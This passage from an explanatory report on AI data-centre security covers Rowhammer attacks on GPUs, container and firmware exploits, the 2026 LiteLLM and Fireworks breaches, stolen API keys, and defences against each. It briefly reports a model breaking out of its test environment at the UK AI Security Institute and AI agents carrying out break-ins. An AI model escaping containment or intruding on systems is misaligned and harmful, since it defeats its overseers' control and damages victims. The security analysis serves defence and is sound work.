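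Large swings can also arise by chance. Alexakis and colleagues modelled a shared site where three big training jobs with slightly different rhythms used 40% of the power. The site's demand still swung by 29% of its average, compared with 12% when the site ran many jobs with widely spread rhythms.

### When Virginia's data centres left the grid

On 10 July 2024, many large sites in Northern Virginia left the grid at once. The trouble began at about 7 p.m., when a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, and each attempt caused another short circuit. In 82 seconds the local voltage dropped six times to between 25% and 40% of normal, for at most 66 milliseconds each time.

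About 1,500 MW of load then disappeared, all of it from data centres, according to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The data centres' own protection systems, not the utility, had disconnected them from the grid and moved them to backup power. Many sites count voltage dips, and after three within a minute they typically stay on backup until staff reconnect them by hand. About 1,260 MW dropped off at the third dip and did not return for hours.

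Supply exceeded the remaining demand, so the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators had to bring it down. NERC judged that neither reached a dangerous level, but warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centres.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. After a single fault on another 230-kilovolt line, almost 3,000 MW of data-centre load switched to backup. The voltage rose as a result, which drove more sites off the grid. In all, about 3,800 MW disconnected, according to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and neighbouring states. That was nearly 4% of PJM's load, about twice the share that set off the simulated European collapse, yet PJM had supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. The comparison makes an 81% blackout from a 2% disturbance harder to believe, but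 it doesn't refute Bit2Watt, because a sudden loss of load is not the same as a repeated swing.

In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at AWS but was writing in a personal capacity, blames copied designs for the disconnection. Each data centre protected itself successfully, but so many use similar settings that they disconnected from the grid at the same time. An attacker who could cause a few short voltage dips might therefore move a whole region's data centres to backup power. Ji and colleagues have not shown that rented GPUs can cause such dips.

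The obvious remedy is to require data centres to stay connected during short voltage dips, but this exposes their equipment to more of each disturbance. Texas has had this requirement since August 2026. FERC (2026), the US energy regulator, has ordered national reliability standards for large computing sites, and the grid operator PJM expects the rules on voltage dips to follow in 2027.

### Breaking into the building's controls

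A more ordinary way to attack power or cooling is to break into the operational technology that runs them. Switchboards, UPS units, pumps and chillers have small controllers that staff can monitor and often adjust over a network. Meta's monitoring system, for example, reads its power and cooling equipment through Modbus and BACnet, two protocols common in factories and office buildings. In their basic forms, neither protocol checks who sent a command.

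An intruder who reached the cooling controls could stop the pumps or raise the target temperature until the servers shut down. Changing a UPS's settings might cause no visible harm until the next voltage dip, when the batteries would fail to take over. Unlike Bit2Watt, these attacks don't require thousands of accelerators, and one central system may control equipment across the whole site.

Hackers have apparently begun breaking into cooling and backup power systems inside data centres, according to Udinmwen's *Flaws in UPS & HVAC systems could collapse an entire data center operation* (2026). It is less clear whether any intruder has used such access to shut a data centre down. Nozomi Networks argues in *Data Center Infrastructure* that data-centre security concentrates on cloud and office systems and neglects cooling and power controls, though Nozomi sells products to protect them.

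### Defences against swings and intruders

Meta evens out the power demand of its training runs with a program that fills pauses in the work with useless calculations. The program can draw nearly 800 watts per accelerator and gives way when the real work needs the chip. On a large training cluster, it eliminated the power swings and slowed the work by less than 3%, but it wastes electricity. It also depends on the customer's cooperation, so an attacker who controls the software can leave it off.

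Smoothing in the chip itself is harder to avoid, because the cloud provider can set it from outside the customer's system. Nvidia's GB200 can limit how fast its power demand rises and falls, and can keep it above a floor of up to 90% of rated power. Choukse and colleagues simulated this setting on a real job's power record and found that it raised energy use by 10.5%. Brief peaks can still reach 110% of rated power, so even with the floor at 90%, a 100 MW job could vary by 20 MW.

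Batteries in the racks waste much less energy. They charge while the accelerators wait and discharge while the accelerators compute, whatever program the customer runs. With the *EasyRider* design, a sudden 80% drop in power draw reaches the grid as a gradual change over tens of seconds. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining rack storage with smoothing in the chips, because batteries large enough to cover the start and end of a job would be very expensive.

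Ji and colleagues also propose batteries, electrical filters and monitoring for suspiciously synchronised jobs. Ordinary meters are too slow to help much with this monitoring. A typical rack meter takes one reading a second, which averages thousands of Bit2Watt swings into a flat line. Dedicated electrical sensors detected the attack much more reliably in the team's tests. For slower swings, Alexakis and colleagues suggest identifying the jobs responsible and shifting their timing so that their peaks and troughs cancel out. This slows computing somewhat, but it works whether or not anyone intended harm.

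To guard against intruders in the control systems, the operator can keep the control network separate from the office and customer networks, and let monitoring software read equipment but not change it. Staff also need to be able to run the breakers, pumps and generators by hand. Meta's servers return to a safe power limit if the central power controller stops sending its regular signal. This protects against a crashed controller, but not against an intruder who keeps the signal running while sending false commands. Even then, circuit breakers would prevent a lasting overload. Simonovich and Beato (2026) add that data centres should agree with grid operators in advance on how to respond to an incident.

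Operators already install much of this protection for reliability. UPS batteries, generators and breakers are standard at large sites, and the Virginia data centres had to switch back to the grid manually. Power smoothing is spreading because utilities have begun to limit swings in demand. Separate control networks are also common, although remote maintenance links often weaken the separation. Fast electrical sensors and checks to detect customers deliberately synchronising their jobs do little for everyday reliability, so an operator would have to pay for them as security measures.

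## GPUHammer and other attacks on shared servers

Attackers who rent accelerators to disturb the power supply, as in Bit2Watt, affect a whole site. Renting also puts their programs next to other people's data, because cloud companies often run several tenants (customers who share hardware) on one server. Many tenants need only one accelerator, or part of one, for a few hours, and sharing keeps the price down. Software provides most of the separation between tenants, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers got past it at several levels.

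### How tenants share a server

Containers are the lightest way to share a server. A container packages a program with the files it needs. All the containers on a server use the same kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. The kernel shows each container only its own files and running programs. This stops one tenant from reading or crashing another's work, unless the kernel or the tools that start the containers have a flaw the tenant can exploit.

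A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor divides the real processor and memory among the virtual machines, with help from circuits in the processor. Even a tenant with full control of the operating system inside a virtual machine should not be able to escape the virtual machine. Hypervisors can have flaws too, and Guo and Tomlinson list escapes from both containers and virtual machines among the threats to AI data centres. But a hypervisor usually gives a tenant fewer functions to attack than a full kernel does.

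Tenants can also share an accelerator. With time-slicing, their programs take turns, typically for a quarter of a second each, but everyone's data can stay in the card's memory between turns. Address tables on the card determine which parts of the memory each program can use. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) separates tenants more strictly by giving each a fixed portion of the chip with its own memory channels. The strictest arrangement gives a whole accelerator to one virtual machine.

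### How GPUHammer ruins a model

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that a tenant on a time-sliced GPU can ruin a neighbour's AI model without access to it. The attack exploits a physical weakness in memory chips, which store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and their charge leaks away, so the chip recharges every row at short intervals. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program opens the same row thousands of times before the next recharge, a bit in a neighbouring row can switch from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Researchers call this technique Rowhammer and have used it against the main memory of ordinary computers for more than a decade.

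The University of Toronto team tested an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes (GB) of memory that cloud companies also rent out. The card recharges its memory every 23 milliseconds. As a defence against Rowhammer, it also tracks which rows programs open most often and recharges their neighbours early, but it can track only 16 rows in each bank (a section of a memory chip). The team therefore opened 24 rows in rotation, timed to match the recharging. This opened each row about 16,000 times per cycle, more than the roughly 12,300 needed to flip the weakest cells. The team tested four banks for 30 hours each and found eight bits it could flip.

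A single flip can sharply reduce a model's accuracy if it hits the right bit. The models in the experiment stored each weight in 16 bits, in a form of scientific notation with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. The top exponent bit is 0 for any weight between −2 and 2, and changing it to 1 normally multiplies the weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.25 becomes 16,384. When the model multiplies its data by that number, the result swamps the other weights' contributions. Two other flips hit digit bits that could change a weight by at most about 6%, and accuracy hardly changed.

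The team attacked five models that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.02%, below the 0.1% expected from random guessing. The other four models fell to 0.12% or less. An owner would soon notice such a drop, so the attack is closer to an outage than to hidden manipulation.

To corrupt a weight, the attacker looks for weak bits in their own part of the memory. They then free the piece that contains one, keep the rows beside it, and wait for the victim's program to load its model into the gap. The attacker can't choose which weight lands on the weak bit, but eight attempts on average were enough to destroy a model's accuracy. The method relied on RAPIDS, a common memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory. It fails if the tenants have separate MIG partitions or separate cards, because the attacker and victim then never share a bank. The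 team found no bit flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, an accelerator built for data centres.

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory would have repaired all eight flips. It stores extra check bits to correct one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. On the A6000, the check bits take up about 6.5% of the memory, and Lin and colleagues measured slowdowns of 3–10% in machine-learning work. ECC is off by default on systems with this card.

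### How GPUThor defeats error correction

In spring 2026, researchers published three attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that flip bits in the card's address tables instead of in a model's weights. An altered entry can point to memory that holds more address tables. The attacker then rewrites those tables to gain access to everything on the card, including other tenants' data.

The attacker can then try to reach the server's main memory. A circuit called an IOMMU limits which parts of it a device can access. Schneier reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that only GPUBreach, of the three attacks, gets administrator control of a server while the IOMMU is on. GPUBreach's discoverers told The Hacker News (2026) that the attack corrupts memory that Nvidia's driver has to share with the card, which triggers flaws in the driver.

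ECC still stopped all three attacks because they flipped so few bits. GeForge, for example, flipped 202 bits on the A6000. In August, the Toronto group got past ECC as well, in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). They found that GPUs merge repeated requests for the same data, which had weakened earlier attacks, and that the memory's defence against Rowhammer acts much less often than researchers had assumed. By avoiding the merging and working around the defence, they could open the important rows up to 6.6 times as often. With ECC off, an A6000 produced about 114,000 flips per GB, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. The most vulnerable card, an A5000, produced about 378,000.

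At that density, two or three bit flips sometimes fall in the same block. On an A6000 with ECC enabled, the attack caused two flips in one block about once an hour. ECC can detect this double error but not correct it, and the card then stops all programs until someone resets it. A cloud system can take up to 20 minutes to recover, so a single attacker can repeatedly interrupt everyone using the card.

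Triple errors are rarer but more useful to an attacker, because ECC can "correct" them to a wrong value without reporting an error. The team found one that let an ordinary program gain administrator access to the server, even with the IOMMU on. Double errors also worked, but only with the IOMMU off, because the card takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down and the attacker must finish before then. Finding suitable bits took four days, and gaining control of the card's memory then took less than two minutes.

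Lin and colleagues demonstrated this takeover only on the A6000. They rented the other three vulnerable GPU models from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn on ECC, which suggests that some providers hadn't followed Nvidia's advice to use it.

The largest AI models mostly run on accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor flipped a bit on the HBM cards tested. But earlier laboratory tests flipped bits in one generation of HBM by opening a row about 20,000 times. An attack pattern designed for HBM might therefore succeed, and the A100's ECC would not reliably stop triple errors. For now, the danger has been proven only for workstation cards, which smaller cloud companies and laboratories use for AI.

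Nvidia now recommends turning on both ECC and the IOMMU, watching for memory errors, and reviewing which tenants share a card. A driver update alone cannot fully fix the problem, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions. Monitoring also has gaps, because the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a silent triple error doesn't trigger the repair mechanism that would alert staff. A more lasting solution is memory that counts how often each row opens, but it requires buying new hardware. The simplest precaution is not to share a card between tenants who don't trust each other, though this restriction makes rented GPUs more expensive, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

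### Nvidia's container toolkit

A flaw in ordinary software gave a malicious tenant the same control with far less effort. In 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found that a container made from three lines of build instructions and a small malicious file could take over its server. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the flaw to the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the GPU and which many AI cloud services use.

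When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program outside it, with full administrator rights on the server. The helper inherited settings from the container, including one that tells Linux to load a particular file of code before anything else. Because the helper started in the container's folder, an attacker could put malicious code there and use the setting to make the helper load it. The code then ran with the same administrator rights and could read, copy or alter the data and models of every other customer on the machine.

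The flaw was most dangerous for services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPUs. A company with no outside tenants was also at risk if its staff ran a container from an untrusted source, even on a server with no connection to the internet. Wiz reported the flaw to Nvidia on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. Nvidia published its security bulletin on 15 July and fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Users who could not update immediately could turn off the helper. Three days after the bulletin, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no attacks that used the flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025).

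Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit the year before. It had also used container escapes to reach customer data at two cloud services, Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz concludes that containers are too weak to be the only barrier between tenants and recommends adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine. Wiz sells cloud security products, but its findings support the advice. If each tenant's containers had run in a separate virtual machine, the attacker would have become administrator of only their own virtual machine.

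### Attacks that survive reinstallation

After a break-in, staff often erase a server's disks and reinstall the operating system. This doesn't remove malicious code from the firmware, the built-in software that runs before and beneath the operating system, because the firmware is stored on separate chips on the motherboard. Altered start-up firmware can tamper with the new operating system as it loads. The baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own firmware and works even while the server is off. An attacker who controls it can wait for the reinstallation to finish and then break in again.

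Nvidia's security researchers tested how far an intruder could get from a BMC. They found 18 flaws in widely used BMC firmware from the US company AMI. They used the BMC's remote screen and keyboard to change the server's start-up options and take control of its operating system without a password. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how they also wrote directly to the chip that holds the start-up firmware and switched off Secure Boot, which should block unauthorised software at start-up.

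Another AMI flaw, CVE-2024-54085, became public in March 2025. The vulnerable BMCs accepted commands without a password if the commands appeared to come from the server itself, which the BMCs checked using an address that any sender could forge. An outsider could therefore create an administrator account. *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, confirmed the flaw on servers including HPE's Cray XD670, which is built for AI work. Eclypsium warns that an attacker could install malicious firmware, damage parts by raising the voltage, or make the server restart endlessly. The attacker might then use that server's BMC to do the same to every other server on the management network.

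Eclypsium knew of no attacks in March. On 25 June, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, without naming the attackers or victims. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. US federal agencies had until 16 July to fix it, as NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records. That was a tight deadline, because AMI sends its patches to more than a dozen manufacturers, each of which has to adapt them for its own machines. The servers' owners then have to take them out of service to install the update.

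Eclypsium found about 1,000 potentially vulnerable BMCs that anyone could reach over the internet. In July 2026, the security firm Lava found 24,650 BMCs with an older weakness that gives anyone who connects enough data to work out the password by trial and error on another computer, according to Techzine's *Old IPMI vulnerability affects over 24,000 servers*. Many were Supermicro machines, whose default password is ten capital letters. A computer that tries a billion passwords a second would get through all of the roughly 141 trillion possibilities in 39 hours. Putting BMCs on an isolated network that neither tenants nor the internet can reach would stop most of these attacks.

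### Tampering before delivery

Someone in the supply chain could alter a server before the buyer's own security measures begin. A 2010 US National Security Agency document leaked by Edward Snowden describes staff intercepting servers and routers in the post, installing surveillance implants and sending the equipment on to the agency's targets.

The evidence for tampering in factories is much weaker. In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to Supermicro motherboards. Supermicro and its customers Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced such a board. IAPS worries about hidden access in cables, cooling and power systems as well as in servers. It considers Chinese-made parts especially risky but does not assume that parts from elsewhere are safe.

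#### Secure boot and the hardware root of trust

Secure boot defends against altered firmware and operating systems. Each piece of software that runs at start-up checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the next piece before starting it. The first check has to come from something an attacker cannot rewrite, so it relies on a hardware root of trust, which is code or keys fixed in a chip. If someone alters the firmware on the way to the buyer, the signature no longer matches and the server should refuse to start.

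Firmware signature checks can have flaws. A BMC firmware file from Supermicro contains a table that lists which parts the signature covers. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Binarly inserted malicious code, moved the genuine code to an unused part of the file, and changed the table to point there. The BMC checked the genuine code, found a valid signature, and installed the malicious code as well. On one model, the attack worked even with the root of trust switched on.

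Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes over a year because Binarly bypassed the first two. The January 2026 versions stopped the attack. When Supermicro published the second round, it had found no evidence that anyone was exploiting the flaws, according to heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards*. An attacker would first have needed administrator access to the BMC, or access to the server before delivery.

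Even a perfect signature check accepts malicious firmware if an attacker has stolen the manufacturer's signing key or bribed someone who uses it. It also doesn't detect an extra chip that leaves the firmware unchanged.

#### Inspection and varied suppliers

Buyers can automatically compare the firmware on every new server with the manufacturer's published version. This also finds outdated firmware, which Eclypsium says almost all new equipment contains. To look for extra chips, staff have to open a server and compare its circuit boards with a trusted example, so they can usually inspect only a sample of the servers.

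Sampling works well for detecting widespread tampering. If 100 servers in a delivery of 10,000 have an implant, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one server has an implant, the chance is 3%. Sampling is therefore unlikely to catch a state that wants to compromise just one server near the model weights, so the few machines that store weights or encryption keys are worth inspecting individually.

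Buying from several suppliers limits how many servers one dishonest supplier can compromise. This protects availability, since an attacker who can shut down one make of server leaves the others running. It helps less against theft, because an attacker may need only one way in, and each additional supplier could provide one. Different makes of server can also share the same software, as the AMI flaw showed when servers from competing manufacturers were found to contain the same BMC software. IAPS recommends that governments identify the parts that come from China and move their production to more trusted countries. This would take years, and the new suppliers would need checking too.

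### Servers with a single tenant

A tenant who rents a whole server doesn't share its GPUs or containers with other customers. This prevents the attack on model weights described in GPUHammer, and a container escape no longer leads directly to another customer's data. Large AI developers often rent whole servers or clusters anyway because their models need them. Renting a whole server is expensive protection for a small customer who needs only a quarter of one accelerator.

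The tenant's own software can still attack the server. *GPUBreach* (2026) warns that a program with ordinary rights could take over a single-tenant machine. In the GPUThor test with ECC on, the attacking program ran on a server without other tenants. Such a program could come from a compromised software package or from an AI agent that runs code on the GPU. According to The Next Web, the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke out of its test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026 without using a hardware flaw. Tenants with a server to themselves therefore need to confine untrusted code in virtual machines and keep ECC and the IOMMU on.

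Previous tenants are a risk too. In 2019, Eclypsium showed that a customer who rented a whole server could leave malicious code in its BMC, where it would remain for the next customer. Erasing the disks doesn't remove this code, so the provider also has to rewrite and check the firmware between customers. The next tenant has to trust the provider to do this, unless the hardware can produce a signed report (an attestation) showing that its firmware is genuine.

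## The 2026 attacks on AI gateways

GPUThor takes days of preparation and detailed knowledge of one type of memory chip. Many of the people who broke into AI services in 2026 needed neither, because they had a stolen key or found unpatched software. AI gateways, which check requests and pass them on to models, are an obvious target for such intruders because a single gateway can hold the keys to a company's accounts with many model providers.

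### What a gateway holds

Without a gateway, a company that uses models from several developers has to write separate code for each. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, offers more than 100 models through one interface. A program sends its request to LiteLLM, which adds the API key for the chosen model and forwards the request. An API key is a long secret string that identifies the account to charge. Anyone with a copy can usually use the account from anywhere, without a password or login code.

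Prompts and answers also pass through the gateway in readable form, since it has to count and filter them. An attacker who controls it can run up bills, read confidential documents, or change an answer before it reaches the user. A gateway doesn't normally store model weights, but if staff have given it more access than it needs, an attacker may be able to use its credentials to reach the company's weight storage.

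### From an exposed gateway to a mining program

In August 2026, Microsoft researchers described attacks on AI systems left exposed to the internet. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) reports that attackers exploited LiteLLM gateways, harvested credentials, set up lasting access and mined cryptocurrency.

Intrusions of this kind usually begin with an automatic scan for machines that answer on the internet. Some have a default password, and others run old software with a flaw that lets outsiders run commands. Once inside, the attacker looks through the environment variables, settings that a program receives when it starts, because developers often keep API keys there. To stay in, the attacker may add their own login key or schedule a task that reinstalls the malicious program after a restart. The attacker then mines cryptocurrency by running calculations on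 the victim's processors, while the victim pays for the machines and electricity.

Installing the missing patch fixes the original vulnerability but doesn't remove an intruder who has already set up another way in, so the owner also has to rebuild the machine and replace every key that was on it. The victim may notice mining because it keeps the processors busy. Someone who used the same access only to read the prompts could be much harder to detect.

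### The malicious LiteLLM package

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Security engineers call this a software supply chain attack. Keeping a gateway off the internet would not have prevented it, because the victims installed the malicious code themselves.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, as the suspected origin of the attack on LiteLLM. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's developers ran it automatically as part of their release process. Halting Problems' *LiteLLM Python SDK PyPI Hijacking & Cascading Trust Failure* reports that the attackers used Trivy to steal a long-lived token that let its holder publish new versions of LiteLLM.

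The first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared at 10:39 UTC and the second 13 minutes later. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, relayed reports that the second version ran its credential stealer every time Python started, so even a program that never used LiteLLM could trigger it. The security company Trend Micro says the code took cloud credentials, keys for logging in to remote machines, and secrets from Kubernetes, which manages containers across many servers. Some victims may not have known they had LiteLLM, because other AI tools, such as DSPy and CrewAI, can install it automatically (*LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked*, 2026).

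A programming error exposed the attack. The attackers' code kept starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed, and researchers at the company FutureSearch investigated. Trend Micro believes the theft would otherwise have continued unnoticed.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts the block at 13:38, three hours after the first upload. Integrity360, another security company, dates the discovery to 11:48, which is hard to reconcile with 40 minutes. Even 40 minutes was long enough for many automated systems to download the newest version without anyone deciding to do so. LiteLLM later checked its last 20 versions and found no sign of tampering.

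One victim was Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The attackers reached it through one stolen publishing token. Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

### The Fireworks breach

Fireworks AI is an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own systems for other companies. It mostly offers open models and has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. David (2026) notes in *Fireworks AI Breach* that Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got them, so outsiders can't tell how long the intrusion went unnoticed.

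Fireworks first reported only the theft of secrets, such as API keys, that a limited number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs. On 9 November it said the theft also included billing information and, for some accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights. The weights were probably from customers' own versions of open models rather than a leading developer's secret model.

By then there had been a second break-in. On 23 October attackers breached a cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines, and a day later they used it to reach those machines and more customer data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks detected this intrusion the day it happened (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). The attackers accessed tens of thousands of files, according to a Bloomberg report cited by AOinform (2026, *Fireworks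 AI, поддерживаемый Nvidia, взломали во второй раз за пару недель*).

Three well-known customers traced their own breaches to Fireworks. On 7 October, an attacker used Fireworks' credentials to read data, including driver's licence details, from a cloud environment that Uber had built for the provider. The access did not trigger Uber's alerts, probably because the valid credentials made it look like the provider's normal work. Uber learned of the theft from Fireworks two days later. Notices in three US states cover at least 7,870 affected people in total, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026).

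Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, gives the most detailed account in *An update on our recent security incident*. The attacker stole a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy records of coding sessions. A few records contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used those credentials to enter some of Cursor's office software, where they found archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials. On 29 October they used one of the newly found credentials to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. The attack did not affect Cursor's app or its official updates.

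Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, lost transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that under 1% of its customers' workspaces were affected and that most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them, though users may have typed names or passwords into the chats. Fireworks told Notion on 6 November that customer data might be involved, 31 days after finding the first intrusion and 13 days after finding the second. According to Gonzales's *Notion Breach Fallout* (2026), Notion later reported that API keys for other companies' services were also exposed.

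Fireworks had promised in its contract with Notion not to keep any data, but it kept some, according to KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026). Notion had no easy way to check whether Fireworks was keeping data while the service was running.

### Selling access to other people's models

The attacks on Fireworks were part of a wave. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and they soon added three more. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed stolen credentials, and Zeabur is closing down as a result. Other platforms named an old system, an outside supplier or a weakness in their build process. Nvidia's Brev service found unauthorised activity that had lasted 16 days. In all the cases with public details, the attackers looked for stored keys, especially keys to AI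 models. SecurityWeek reported that intruders had also reached such keys in May at Braintrust, which helps customers test their AI systems.

Read and McCarthy of Wiz tracked two of the stolen keys. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested each key with a single request from a home internet address. For several days a small program made between 14 and 120 calls a day, apparently to check that the keys still worked. On the fourth day, someone used one of the keys to try models from many developers, and heavy use began a few hours later. In 30 hours the attacker made about 800,000 calls, more than seven a second, and about 90% succeeded. The calls stopped only when the owner's defences dealt with the compromised key.

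Criminals sell this access through illicit services that charge less than the real provider, and the legitimate customer gets the bill. This is known as LLMjacking. Greig reports that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, has seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day and $1 million in total at some organisations. Fireworks also attributed its breaches to a financially motivated group.

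Some buyers may want a leading model's answers to train their own model on. OpenCode and CommandCode, two of the October victims, said this was the attackers' purpose. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, argue that Anthropic's efforts to stop such copying have pushed attackers towards inference providers. This is plausible, since requests made with a real customer's key are harder to recognise as suspicious.

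### Why nobody has seen states steal weights this way

None of these attacks closely resembles the one RAND worries about most, in which a state copies the weights of a leading model. The publicly known intruders mostly wanted money, and a stolen API key gives access to a model but not to its weights. The theft of incomplete weights from Fireworks comes closest, but the suspected thieves were criminals rather than a state.

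But states can use the same entry points. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, tried to compromise software suppliers with ARTEX, a system that uses AI agents for hacking. An intelligence service has no reason to use an expensive secret technique if it can get in with an engineer's credentials.

Undetected or unreported theft is also a simpler explanation for the lack of public evidence than an absence of theft. Reselling access produces a huge bill and mining slows down the victim's machines, but a spy who copies a file leaves the original in place and has good reason to stay hidden. Even the LiteLLM thieves might have gone unnoticed if they had written better code. Victims also don't always report break-ins, as OpenAI's 2023 breach showed.

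The absence of public reports of a theft is stronger evidence against one if a theft would probably have become public. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a certain model. If such a theft had a 90% chance of becoming public by now, the absence of reports should lower the estimate to about 9%. If it had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. RAND's interviews suggest that few major state operations become public, so the second case is probably closer to the truth, though the absence of reports isn't evidence that a theft has happened.

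### Making stolen credentials less useful

Short-lived credentials would have limited several of these attacks. A key that expired after an hour might have passed the first test in the case that Read and McCarthy followed, but it would have been useless when the heavy traffic began four days later. Expiry helps less if the intruder is still inside the system that receives the new keys. Some services offer only permanent keys, which staff have to replace by hand.

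A company can also restrict a key so that it works only from approved network addresses. Cursor now restricts more of its credentials in this way. This restriction would have blocked the calls from home internet addresses, because the genuine traffic came from a provider's servers. A spending limit on each key would cap the loss even if every other measure failed.

Permissions also matter, although narrow ones don't always help. The key Cursor gave to Fireworks could only read files, so the attacker could not alter them but could still read the other credentials they contained.

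#### Separate networks

A gateway has to accept requests from users, but its administration page can sit on an internal network that outsiders can't reach. The gateway needs to contact only a short list of model providers, so a firewall can block all its other outgoing connections. This makes it much harder for a malicious program to send out stolen keys or join a mining operation.

The second Fireworks intrusion shows why research machines need their own network too. The attackers started at an outside company's site and obtained customer data. Fireworks has since isolated the affected systems and removed some of the routes between them. Separation slows engineers down because they can no longer move data freely between experiments and the live service.

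#### Signed and pinned packages

A digital signature can tie a package to the source code and the automated process that produced it. The malicious LiteLLM versions had no matching release on GitHub, where the project publishes its source code, so a tool that required one would have rejected them. A signature would not have helped if the attackers had inserted their code into the normal release process, because that process would have signed it.

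Pinning is cruder but worked in March. The developer specifies the exact version of each package to install, ideally with a checksum. This is a short string calculated from the package file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. LiteLLM's official ready-made container used pinned versions, so customers who ran it were safe from the malicious ones.

#### Logs

Monitoring software can raise an alarm when a key is used from a new country or to call dozens of models for the first time. It needs a record of normal behaviour for comparison. A copy of the logs should be kept on another machine so that an intruder can't erase them. Watching only for failed logins misses an attacker who has the right credentials, as Uber's silent alerts illustrate.

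Detailed logs also give thieves more to steal. Cursor's session records and Notion's chat transcripts were kept because they were useful for training and analysis. Companies can remove passwords from such records before storing them and delete the records early, but investigators will then have less evidence after an attack. A supplier's promise to store nothing is weak protection. Nanos and colleagues report that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers, withdrew 125 listings that had made this promise after researchers found providers breaking it.

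### Less time to patch

A software patch fixes a flaw but also helps attackers find it, because they can compare the old code with the new. Skilled people used to need days or weeks to turn that difference into a working attack, and many companies relied on this delay. AI models can now do much of this work faster.

They also find flaws that people had missed. In *PHP2Shell*, Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) used AI to find critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The underlying errors were decades old, and proving them exploitable took a chain of steps at the limit of what human researchers could manage. Every PHP version of the past ten years had at least one of the flaws. The PHP project published fixes on 21 October, and the researchers urged everyone to install them immediately.

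Monthly patching protects servers much less when attackers can build attacks quickly. For example, a company that installs patches once a month leaves each patch waiting an average of 15 days. If attackers need 20 days to build an attack, the company's servers are vulnerable to it for less than two days on average. If they need one day, the average rises to 14 days.

Attackers also move faster once they are inside. In July, an AI agent system carried out a break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face from start to finish, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It reached internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered any public models. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a team of agents. Staff who review alerts the next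 morning would be too late to stop such an attack, so the gateway needs to be able to suspend a suspicious key automatically, even though this will sometimes cut off a genuine customer.

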